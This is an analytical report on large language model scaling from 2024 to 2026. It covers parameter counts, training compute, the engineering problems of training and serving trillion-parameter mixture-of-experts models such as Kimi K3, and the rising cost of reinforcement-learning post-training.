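Another cause, the switch to the Chinchilla ratio, could happen only once. Partly for this reason, Erdil expected models to grow again, with an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil thought that generation would probably arrive in the first half of 2025. Models did grow, but most released ones apparently did so later, since Interconnects found in June 2025 that they were still mostly no larger.

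### Had pretraining reached its limit?

On 13 December 2024, the day Epoch AI published Erdil's analysis, Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Sutskever was a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence. He argued that chips and computing clusters keep improving, but the supply of training data doesn't keep growing because there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. He named agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model is used as possible successors to pre-training.

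Many people took the talk as confirmation that making models larger had stopped improving them much. In early 2025 Epoch AI argued instead that progress since GPT-4 had been slow because hardly anyone had tried a much larger training run. GPT-4 had used about ten times as much computation as any model before it, and most of its successors had used roughly the same amount. The exception was xAI's Grok 3, which used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It was only somewhat better than the best rival models, but far better than Grok 2, which had used a tenth to a fifteenth as much computation. Epoch considered the comparison with Grok 2 fairer, because xAI's methods were less efficient than its rivals'.

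Labs can also pause for practical reasons. The chips for a training run cost about ten times as much as the run itself, because they last for years and the run takes months. By Epoch's figures, a lab therefore needs $3 billion or more for hardware to do a $300 million run. Labs also have a reason to wait, because better algorithms will let them train a better model on the same chips next year.

OpenAI tested scale with GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025. The company called it its largest model for chat and the next step in scaling pretraining, which it said would also give reasoning and agents a stronger foundation. Altman described it as "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. It cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, 15 times as much. Epoch had expected the new generation to raise prices only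 two- to threefold.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of the factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 38.2% for its predecessor, GPT-4o, and testers preferred its replies. But on the AIME mathematics competition it scored 36.7%, while o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3%. Many users could hardly tell GPT-4.5 from GPT-4o. In April OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, the service through which developers use its models, because GPT-4.1 matched or outperformed it on many important tasks at much lower cost. Developers lost access in July.

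The episode is better evidence about prices and timing than about the limits of pretraining, though it is often cited as proof that pretraining had stopped producing gains. OpenAI was selling a very large model without reasoning training just as reasoning was producing big gains at low cost. The SimpleQA result suggests that the extra pretraining improved the model, but few customers would pay 15 times as much for the improvement.

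Google revived the argument in November 2025 with Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader there, credited the improvement over Gemini 2.5 to better pretraining and post-training. He said it was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Google did not publish the model's size or the amount of training computation, so the gain could have come from better data or design rather than scale. A week later, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. The two claims are compatible if Google's gains came mainly from research.

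The data shortage has not yet stopped labs from using more tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the company's larger V4 model. These figures don't show how much of the increase was new human writing, the resource Sutskever expected to run out.

### Total size and active size

The sizes of many open-weight models are public. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives R1's size, which is also V3's because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model. The table also draws on Xiaomi's comparison of base models, the technical report on MiMo-V2-Flash, and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

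| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | 309 billion | 15 billion | 4.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | March 2026 | More than 1 trillion | 42 billion | About 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
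| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

The French company Mistral also reached a trillion total parameters with Large 4, whose weights it released in late October 2026 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

"Small to very large" is a fair description of the change in total parameters. Kimi K3 is about four times the size of DeepSeek-V3 and seven times the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest prominent open-weight model of mid-2024. But Llama is dense, so all 405 billion of its parameters are active, nearly four times as many as in K3. Measured by active parameters, open-weight models became much smaller after Llama, stayed small while their totals passed a trillion, and had only partly grown back by the time of K3.

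Training computation doesn't follow total parameter count either, so an open-weight model with a trillion parameters can take much less computation to train than its size suggests. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters and was trained on twice as many tokens, but it took about a quarter as much computation, 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 3 took about 30 times as much as V4-Pro.

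Total parameters still matter for a model's factual knowledge. Among the mixture-of-experts models that Li tested, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores on obscure facts, while active parameters explained only 41%. This makes sense because a model can store a fact in an expert that most tokens never use.

### How large is Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic has not published a parameter count for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The leaked draft described the new tier as larger than Opus. In the system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details. It charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times the prices for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI,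 Anthropic also did not disclose the size, architecture or training methods of its June models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Anthropic's prices have not followed model size closely enough to conclude from the price of Mythos Preview that it is five times the size of Opus. In November 2025 Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds with the release of Opus 4.5, although Li's estimates for Opus 4.1 and 4.5 are nearly identical, at 847 billion and 892 billion parameters. Fable 5, which belongs to the same class as Mythos, costs $10 and $50. Anthropic also offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so its price did not have to suit a mass market.

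Another way to estimate how much computation Mythos's training took is from Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed on this basis that it took around 10²⁷ operations. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar figure. The calculation assumes a cluster using 300 megawatts of electricity, enough for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Running for three months at 40% of its maximum speed, the cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Both figures are estimates of how much computation Anthropic could have used, not measurements of how much it did use.

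Even the exact amount of training computation would not be enough to determine the model's size. By the formula, 10²⁷ operations would be enough to train 1.7 trillion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens, or half as many parameters on twice as many tokens. The total parameter count would also depend on how sparse the model is, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

The claim that Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters has spread widely without any support from Anthropic. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* attributes one version to the website Geeky Gadgets and notes that no company announcement or technical paper supports it. In the comments on *Reevaluating AI 2027*, one person gives the number from memory. Another estimates 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters for a large 2026 model, and says only that Mythos 5 might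 be close to that.

Li's estimate for Fable 5, based on factual questions, is about 3.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, so 10 trillion is possible but near the top. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 1.6 trillion. The method does poorly with models that often decline to answer, which is why it puts Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion. The results also depend on scoring. An earlier version of the paper, which penalised wrong answers, put Opus 4.6 at about 5.3 trillion.

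Informed guesses about a model's size can be far off. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's details, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported an estimate of 50 billion active parameters, less than half the real figure. The leaked draft about Mythos is good evidence that Anthropic built a model larger than Opus, but there is no comparable evidence of how much larger.

### Why labs went back to size

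Sparser designs, which use a smaller share of their parameters for each token, made very large models practical. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a commentary on Moonshot's report, describes the finding that adding experts improved the model's predictions even when the computation per token stayed the same. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forecast on LessWrong, estimates that a dense model would need about three times as much training computation to match a model that uses one parameter in eight, and about six times as much to match one that uses one in thirty. This fits the step from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2, which has over 50% more parameters in total but uses fewer for each token.

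K3 uses a slightly larger share of its parameters for each token than K2 does, so sparsity does not explain the increase in size. Moonshot more than tripled the number of active parameters, so training on each token takes more computation. A more efficient design partly made this possible. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, K3's changes to architecture and training let it reach the same prediction error as K2 with about 2.5 times less computation.

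New chips reduced the cost of serving large models. Kimi K3 stores most of its parameters in four bits each, so it needs at least 1.4 trillion bytes of memory. A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 billion bytes, while one with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has about 2.3 trillion. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends linking 64 or more chips. Each chip can then hold a few experts and use them for many customers at once, so the cost of a token depends more on the active parameters than on the total. OpenAI did not have this advantage on the same scale in February 2025, when Altman said the company had run out of GPUs for GPT-4.5.

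Better chips make both large and small models cheaper to run, so a lab still needs customers who will pay extra for a large one. By the summer of 2026, such customers existed. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at an annual rate of $100 billion. Moonshot could charge $15 per million output tokens for K3, five times Xiaomi's price for MiMo-V2-Pro. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts this with R1, which had sold as a cheap substitute.

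Agents probably help because customers can compare prices per finished job instead of per token. Neurohive reports that K3 scored four points below Fable 5 on Moonshot's own coding test, at 38% of the cost. Customers couldn't compare GPT-4.5 this way, since it mostly gave somewhat better replies to the same questions. But the revenue figures cover all kinds of AI use, and they can't show whether agents led the labs to build larger models or simply made those models easier to sell.

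According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that open-weight developers kept improving RL and other post-training while their base models stayed at around a trillion parameters. It expected these developers to converge on similar results and fall further behind the closed labs unless their base models grew too. OpenAI had similarly argued for GPT-4.5 that a stronger base model would make RL more effective.

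DeepSeek's two V4 models offer some support. When allowed to reason for longer, V4-Flash came close to the much larger V4-Pro on reasoning, but it did worse on knowledge and on the most complex agent tasks. Xiaomi's base models differ in a similar way. The version with 1.02 trillion parameters fixed 35.7% of a set of software problems, compared with 30.8% for the version with 310 billion, though it was less than a point better at trivia. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the larger models also used more computation.

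Some labs may already have less reason to build very large models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a new base model that matches V4-Pro overall, including on world knowledge, with far fewer active parameters. DeepSeek partly credits better training data.

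## Why is a very large base model harder to build?

Doubling a model's active parameters doubles the arithmetic in the formula for training computation, and a lab can handle that by buying twice as many chips. But the lab also has to store the model, move data between its parts and keep thousands of chips working together for months, which the formula leaves out. Some of these problems grow faster than the model, and others appear only when a run is close to full size.

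### Fitting the model into memory

The four-bit format that shrinks Kimi K3 to 1.4 terabytes did not make pretraining easier, because Moonshot AI introduced it only afterwards, when it began training the model to imitate examples.

During pretraining, each parameter needs much more memory. A common recipe stores a two-byte working copy of the parameter and a two-byte gradient, which measures how a small change in the parameter would affect the model's error. The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, adds three four-byte numbers: a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages based on past gradients. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 45 terabytes for K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of 560 Nvidia H100 chips before they had processed any text.

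Processing text also takes memory, because training works backwards through the network and needs the intermediate results from every layer. For Kimi K2, which is a little over a third of K3's size, Moonshot recalculated some of these results when it needed them, stored others in fewer bits and moved the rest to ordinary computer memory. *Kimi K2* reports that the parameters and gradients alone took about 6 terabytes, spread over 256 chips. Moonshot divided the layers into 16 consecutive stages and split the experts in each stage among 16 chips. Other groups of 256 chips held copies of the model and worked on different text.

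Each kind of division requires chips to exchange data. The chips in one stage pass their results to the next, and the copies combine their gradients at every update. Dividing up the experts is especially demanding, because each token has to be sent to its chosen experts in every layer, and the results have to come back before the next layer can start. K3 sends each token, as a list of 3,584 numbers, to 16 experts in each of 92 layers. That is about 5.3 million numbers sent out per token and about as many returned, minus any that stay on the same chip.

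Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, point out that K2 sent lists twice as long to half as many experts. By compressing the lists, Moonshot could double the number of active experts without adding to the traffic. They also derive how long a chip spends communicating compared with calculating:

communication time / calculation time = (P × F) / (6 × m × B) × (1 − 1/E)

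P is the number of bytes the chips exchange for each number in the list, F is the chip's calculating speed, and B is the speed of its link to other chips. E is the number of chips that share the experts, and m is the width of each expert's inner layer. If a new chip calculates twice as fast but its link is only 1.5 times as fast, communication takes a third longer relative to calculation, and the chip may spend more of its time waiting. Wider experts help because they do more calculation on each list they receive. K3's experts are 3,072 wide, compared with 2,048 in K2, which cuts communication time relative to calculation time by a third. Chen and colleagues think this is also why several other recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, use a width of 3,072.

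### Loss spikes and runaway attention

During pretraining, developers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. It normally falls fast at first and then slowly. A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss. The model sometimes recovers by itself, but if it doesn't, the lab has to go back to a saved copy and loses the training done since then.

Google's training loss spiked about 20 times in 2022 while it was training the largest version of PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. The smaller versions had no spikes. After each spike, Google's engineers restarted from about 100 steps before it and skipped a few hundred batches of text. When they trained an earlier copy of the model on the skipped text, no spike occurred, so the text alone was not the cause. The spikes seemed to occur only when the model was in a particular state and trained on a particular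 batch, and nobody could have predicted them from the smaller runs.

One known source of instability is attention, the part of the network that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. For every token, the model calculates a query, which represents the kind of information relevant to that token, and a key, which represents the kind of information the token contains. Multiplying a token's query by an earlier token's key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. With scores of 2 and 1, two earlier tokens get 73% and 27% of the attention. With scores of 20 and 10, the first gets more than 99.99%. The model then gives the second token almost no weight, and training can do very little to correct this.

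The basic design doesn't limit these attention scores. Training adjusts the matrices that produce the queries and the keys, and if both double, the score quadruples. When Moonshot trained a trial model with 53 billion parameters using the Muon optimiser, the highest scores rose past 1,000. Moonshot had chosen Muon because models learn more from each token with it than with AdamW, the usual optimiser.

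Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, rescales the query and key matrices themselves. After each update, it checks the highest score produced by each attention head, which is one of the many attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. If that score exceeds a threshold, τ, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key matrices by √(τ / highest score). In K2, τ was 100, so if a head's highest score is 400, the factor is √(100/400), or 0.5. Halving both matrices reduces every score in that head to a quarter, which brings the highest down to 100. Heads whose scores don't exceed the threshold are unaffected. K2's attention design shares some key parameters among heads, so the actual procedure is slightly more complicated. Moonshot uses the name MuonClip for the combination of Muon and QK-Clip.

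With MuonClip, Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike. About 13% of the attention heads needed clipping at least once during the first 70,000 steps. After that, attention scores fell and no heads needed clipping. Nobody trained K2 at full size without the clip, so the evidence that it was necessary comes from the smaller trial. DeepSeek had trained V3 on nearly as many tokens with AdamW and reported no irrecoverable spikes. MuonClip therefore made a more efficient optimiser safe to use at a size where stable training was already possible.

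Muon may make it harder to distribute tokens evenly among experts, a side effect described in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (October 2026). Uneven distribution was also one of the main difficulties with K3.

### What broke in Kimi K3

K2 used 8 of 384 experts for each token, and K3 uses 16 of 896. According to codepointer, two parts of the standard design failed at this sparsity.

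The numbers passing through the experts became too large. A token's route now included roughly four matrix multiplications in a row, with nothing to restrain the result. If each made the numbers three times as large, they would grow 81-fold in one layer. This is especially dangerous in training that uses few bits per number, because such formats cover a limited range. Moonshot added a step that rescales the experts' combined output. It also changed the function inside each expert, which multiplies two quantities together. K3 passes each quantity x through this formula first:

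β × tanh(x / β)

The result is almost the same as x when x is small, and it never exceeds β. Moonshot set β to 4 for one quantity and 25 for the other, so their product cannot exceed 100.

The router also began to send more tokens to some experts than to others. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so one that receives slightly more at the start improves faster and then receives even more, while others stop learning. An uneven load also slows the whole system, since every chip has to wait for the busiest one. To balance the load in V3, DeepSeek added an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every update, it lowered the bias of overloaded experts by a fixed amount and raised the bias of underloaded ones by the same amount. If the amount is 0.001 and a bias is wrong by 0.2, the correction takes 200 updates. A larger amount corrects the bias faster but overshoots. With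 nearly 900 experts, Moonshot could not find an amount that worked well.

K3 calculates each bias directly, using quantile balancing. In a batch of a million tokens, each expert should receive 1,000,000 × 16 / 896, or about 17,857. For every token, the system records the score an expert would have to beat to be among the 16 chosen. It then finds the bias that would have put each expert above that score for 17,857 tokens, and uses it for the next batch. Neurohive reports that the loads even out within a few steps. Because the tokens are spread over many chips, each chip sends only the number of scores in each of about a thousand ranges, which is accurate enough.

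Loads can still be uneven at a given moment, so Moonshot wrote MoonEP, software that temporarily copies busy experts onto other chips until every chip has the same number of tokens. Earlier systems used a manually set limit on the number of copies and failed when no arrangement fit within it. Moonshot proved that a perfectly even arrangement always exists if each chip has room for as many extra experts as it normally holds. With 896 experts on 64 chips, that would mean room for 14 extra experts per chip.

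A third difficulty came from K3's million-token context. Three-quarters of K3's attention layers keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of an entry for every token, and older content in the summary fades. The fast method computes this in blocks of 16 tokens and divides by the fraction that remains. In the predecessor, Kimi Linear, that fraction could be so close to zero that the result was too large for the chip's number format, so part of the work had to use a slower method. K3 keeps at least e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, at each token. The smallest possible fraction after 16 tokens is therefore e⁻⁸⁰, and dividing by it gives about 5.5 × 10³⁴, below the format's limit of roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸.

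For the part of a model that handles images, developers usually start with a pretrained vision network. When Moonshot AI tried this for K3, the gradients jumped frequently, so it trained its own network from scratch. Training was steadier, and the network scored just as well.

Moonshot claims that all this brought a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2, a figure that counts only operations, not time or money. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* (2026) credits MoonEP with part of the gain, but MoonEP makes the same operations run faster, so it should not affect this figure. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* classes nearly all the new components as more efficient replacements for existing ones. The exception is attention residuals, which let a layer directly use the output of much earlier layers. Chen and colleagues report that these made training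 about 1.25 times as efficient in separate tests. If that also holds for K3, everything else, including better data, accounts for a factor of about two.

### How many chips does it take to run K3?

Moonshot AI recommends linking at least 64 chips to run K3 efficiently, but the model can run on fewer. Chen and colleagues found that it fit on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. It didn't fit on a server with eight B200s, so they had to spread its layers over more than one server, and speculative decoding then stopped working.

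The remaining memory on the B300 server held the working notes for about 3.25 million tokens. Chen and colleagues tested the server with recorded sessions of a coding agent, in which a typical request contained 142,000 tokens. Once the server was handling more than about eight requests at a time, it had to discard notes it would soon need again. The share of text for which it could reuse stored notes fell below 10%, although 95% was possible in principle. A single server can therefore run K3 for a small team, but a company with many customers has good reason to follow Moonshot's advice.

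K3 would be even harder to serve without its fixed-size summaries. By codepointer's figures, a million-token job needs about 28 gigabytes of working notes, but would need about 107 gigabytes if all 93 layers used the older design.

### Chips that fail

In most large training runs, every chip has to finish its part of a step before any can begin the next, so one broken chip can stop thousands. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 H100 chips, or about one every three hours. Meta confirmed or suspected faulty hardware in 78% of them. The company still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time, mostly through automatic restarts.

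At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and each stop would idle six times as many chips as in the smaller run. If a restart took ten minutes, the smaller run would lose about 5% of its time and the larger one about a third. A lab that builds a bigger cluster therefore also has to make recovery faster.

Labs have kept large training runs productive despite chip failures. ByteDance reported in 2025 that a three-month training job on 9,600 chips had been productive 97% of the time. For Gemini 2.5, Google built a system that continues with fewer chips when some fail, and loses tens of seconds per failure instead of ten minutes or more. Its chips spent 93.4% of the run calculating, but about 4.5% of the steps were repeats, because engineers had gone back to investigate or undo a problem with the model.

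Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong answers. Google's system repeated about 0.25% of training steps because the results looked suspicious, and around 6% of those turned out to involve hardware errors. That is only about one or two steps in 10,000, but a single corrupted update can spread to every copy of the model.

### Small trials for a run that happens once

A lab can seldom afford to repeat a full-size training run. If it discovers a flaw two-thirds of the way through a $300 million run, it has already spent $200 million and used months of its cluster's time. The lab therefore tests its design choices on a series of small models, fits a curve to the results and extrapolates to the full-size model.

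The settings are particularly hard to choose because the best ones change with size. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each update moves the parameters. Training becomes unstable if it is too high and wastes computation if it is too low. Researchers have rules for adjusting such settings as a dense model grows, but a mixture of experts can grow in more ways, by having more experts, larger ones or more layers. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) derives rules for these cases, and *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) looks for a way to carry settings over to large models that takes less computation. Both papers appeared this year, which suggests the problem was still open when labs were already training models with over a trillion parameters.

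Neurohive reports that Moonshot searched again for the best batch size, learning rate, model shape and number of tokens per parameter for K3, rather than relying on K2's settings. Moonshot also compared two schedules for lowering the learning rate during training and found that each worked best with different settings. Testing both with the same settings would have favored whichever schedule those settings happened to suit. Such a mistake does little harm in a small trial but may carry over into the full run.

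Moonshot had also tested K3's new attention design in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model it released in October 2025. A quarter of K3's layers still use an older kind of attention. According to Jianlin Su, a Moonshot researcher cited by Chen and colleagues, this is because Moonshot had not found a better one and did not want to change too many things at once.

Small trial runs can't reveal every problem, as PaLM's loss spikes showed. A software bug that occurs once in millions of operations may never appear in a small run but appear daily in a large one. While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers investigated several problems that seemed separate but all came from one rare bug in a standard function for adding numbers.

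### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth on 5 April 2025, while still training it on 32,000 chips using eight-bit numbers. Behemoth was a mixture of experts with nearly 2 trillion total parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta had already used it as a teacher for a smaller model, Llama 4 Maverick, released the same day. Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests.

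In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release until autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back after poor internal results, and that members of Meta's new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning it. Meta has not released the model.

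That July, SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Chen and colleagues' article, blamed three technical problems: an attention design that divided text into blocks and left the model weak at connecting ideas across them, a change partway through the training run in how the model assigned tokens to experts, and flaws in the training data. Meta has not published its own account, so this is the view of a well-informed outsider.

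The size of Behemoth's training run was probably not the main problem. If Meta trained it on all 30 trillion tokens in its dataset, the run took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third more than Llama 3.1 405B. But Meta had kept to a standard dense design for Llama 3 because it was more stable. With Behemoth, it switched to a mixture of experts and a new kind of attention while increasing the total number of parameters fivefold. If SemiAnalysis is right, Meta had not tested a design choice well enough in small trials and had to change it partway through a run it could not easily restart.

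### Why the work is also getting easier

Fifteen months after Meta announced Behemoth, Moonshot, a much smaller company, released a model with more total parameters. Moonshot had better hardware to work with. The 45 terabytes that would fill the memory of 560 H100s fit on about 160 B300s, and using fewer chips means fewer failures. Nvidia also sells systems that link 72 chips as closely as an older server linked eight, so a large share of the traffic between experts can stay on fast connections.

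Training with fewer bits per number reduces memory use, data traffic and calculation time. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for V3 in eight-bit numbers, and found in smaller trials that this changed the loss by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. Using fewer bits also makes the model less tolerant of very large values, so a lab has to put some effort into limits like those in K3.

Labs can also copy each other's solutions. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces K3's compressed attention, balancing method and division of experts back to DeepSeek. Moonshot in turn published its attention software and MoonEP, along with a 47-page report. But it did not release its training data, and other labs can't learn from the software which settings will suit a different model.

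AI models now do some of the work as well. An early version of K3 did most of Moonshot's optimisation of the low-level programs that run on its chips. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on four families of chips, each needing its own software. In a video Anthropic made for investors in November 2026, its co-founder Tom Brown says that supporting a new family used to take dozens of engineers several months (transcribed by Willison, 2026). This year, Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days.

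In that part of the video, Brown mainly discusses what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, which are discoveries that let it train an equally good model with less computation. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that would have taken 100 units of computation takes 25. Brown says that multipliers "stack", so a twofold and a threefold multiplier would together give a sixfold one, but this is true only if they remove different kinds of waste. He was speaking to prospective investors in Anthropic, and did not list the multipliers or say how large they had been.

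A separate disclosure gives some support. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic as stating that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less. An Anthropic researcher confirmed that the figure includes post-training. Grok 3 took about three times as much in early 2025, yet many later Claude models are far better. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic was referring to most of the models it released this year, so Mythos and Fable may have used more, and the statement is compatible with estimates of around 10²⁷ for Mythos.

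Compute multipliers make it much easier to rebuild last year's model, but they help less when a lab wants to train the largest model it can. As Brown says, the lab can also keep using all 100 units of compute and build a model that would once have taken 400. Its cluster is then as big as before and breaks down as often, and the lab is relying on new methods that it has tried only on smaller models.

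## How do the two shifts multiply each other's costs, and who can keep up?

At about two operations per active parameter for each token, the cost of one attempt at a task is roughly:

operations ≈ 2 × N × T

An attempt takes about 2NT operations, where N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens in the attempt. A model with 10 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens therefore needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Ten times as many active parameters or ten times as many tokens would multiply that by ten, and both together would multiply it by a hundred. Learning from the attempt adds computation in the same proportion, so the ratio stays at a hundred.

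The formula leaves out attention, which further increases the compute needed for long attempts. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so an attempt ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) identifies this as one of the obstacles to post-training open models. DeepSeek added a small network that quickly scores the earlier tokens and passes only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones to the full calculation, which is about 2% of the text at the end of a 100,000-token rollout. The small network still has to score every earlier token, but each score takes little compute.

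In September 2026, Xiaomi published live figures, including costs, from the RL training of MiMo-V2.6. According to 凤凰网's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 25,088 attempts. By 17 September, the larger model, Pro, had made about 301,000 attempts for $806,349, or $2.68 each. The smaller model, Flash, had made about 426,000 for $354,499, or $0.83 each. Attempts averaged about 83,000 tokens for Pro and 95,000 for Flash.

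Pro cost 3.7 times as much per token as Flash. Earlier Pro and Flash models had 42 billion and 15 billion active parameters, a ratio of 2.8. If the sizes have not changed much, the cost rose somewhat faster than the formula predicts.

RL tokens also cost far more than pretraining tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens of pretraining. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, that is 36 cents per million tokens. Xiaomi was paying about $32 per million RL tokens, roughly 90 times as much, for a model that probably has a similar number of active parameters. RL requires only a third more arithmetic per token, so much of the difference presumably comes from generating text one token at a time and waiting for tools and slow rollouts. The two companies may also count their costs differently.

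### How labs divide their computation

DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to post-train V3 in 2024, about 0.2% of the model's 2.788 million total. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the R1 models whose reasoning V3 also learned from. A year later, the company reported a post-training budget for V3.2 of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that refers to V3's original pretraining run, V3.2's post-training took over 266,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times as many as V3's.

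By then, Elon Musk's company xAI had gone much further. *Grok 4*, its July 2025 launch announcement, said xAI had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run RL "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, published in The Information, reported that Grok 4 had received ten times as much RL computation as Grok 3. Neither source gives a total. If "pretraining scale" means as much computation as Grok 3's pretraining, Grok 4's RL took about 30 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's entire pretraining. But the phrase could mean only that xAI used the same cluster.

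Luo Fuli says MiMo-V2.6 was probably the largest single RL run so far in open models. In 凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), she describes a team of a few dozen people who put all their computing power into testing how far RL would scale. But the two runs together cost only about $30,900 an hour, and Xiaomi released the models four days after the figures above. Even if both runs continued at that rate until the release, they would have cost about $4 million. That is less than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for all of V3's training, and a closed lab could afford many runs of that size.

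Open developers are still increasing their RL budgets. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (4 December 2026) describes RL on a 3-trillion-parameter model with a million-token context window, using a cluster of 10,000 chips. Combining a very large model with very long attempts is expensive, and until recently few companies outside the United States had tried it.

The final training run is also only part of what a lab spends. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their research computing costs before listing their shares, and Epoch AI compared these with earlier figures for OpenAI. At all three companies, final runs used less than half of the computation for research and development. The rest went to things like experiments and abandoned attempts. In theory a follower needs fewer experiments, because it can see what worked for others. MiniMax put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI, but Zhipu did not, and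 Epoch calls the evidence inconclusive.

Serving customers competes for the same chips. According to ChinaTalk, Lin estimated at AGI-Next that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He said American labs put a huge amount of their computing power into research for the next generation of models, while Qwen used most of its own to meet delivery commitments.

### Do agents need a large base?

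A lab could avoid much of the multiplied cost by giving a small model a lot of agentic RL. Whether this can work depends partly on whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it already has, which researchers began to dispute in 2025.

The dispute is about a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is:

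1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and a harder one 2% of the time. RL raises the first success rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero. The trained model looks much better on a single attempt, averaging 47.5% against the base model's 26%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

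Yang Yue and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in April 2025. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The team concluded that current RL methods mostly made the models sample good answers more often, and could even narrow the range of problems they could solve. Distillation did not have this limit, because a teacher model could supply ways of reasoning that the student had never used.

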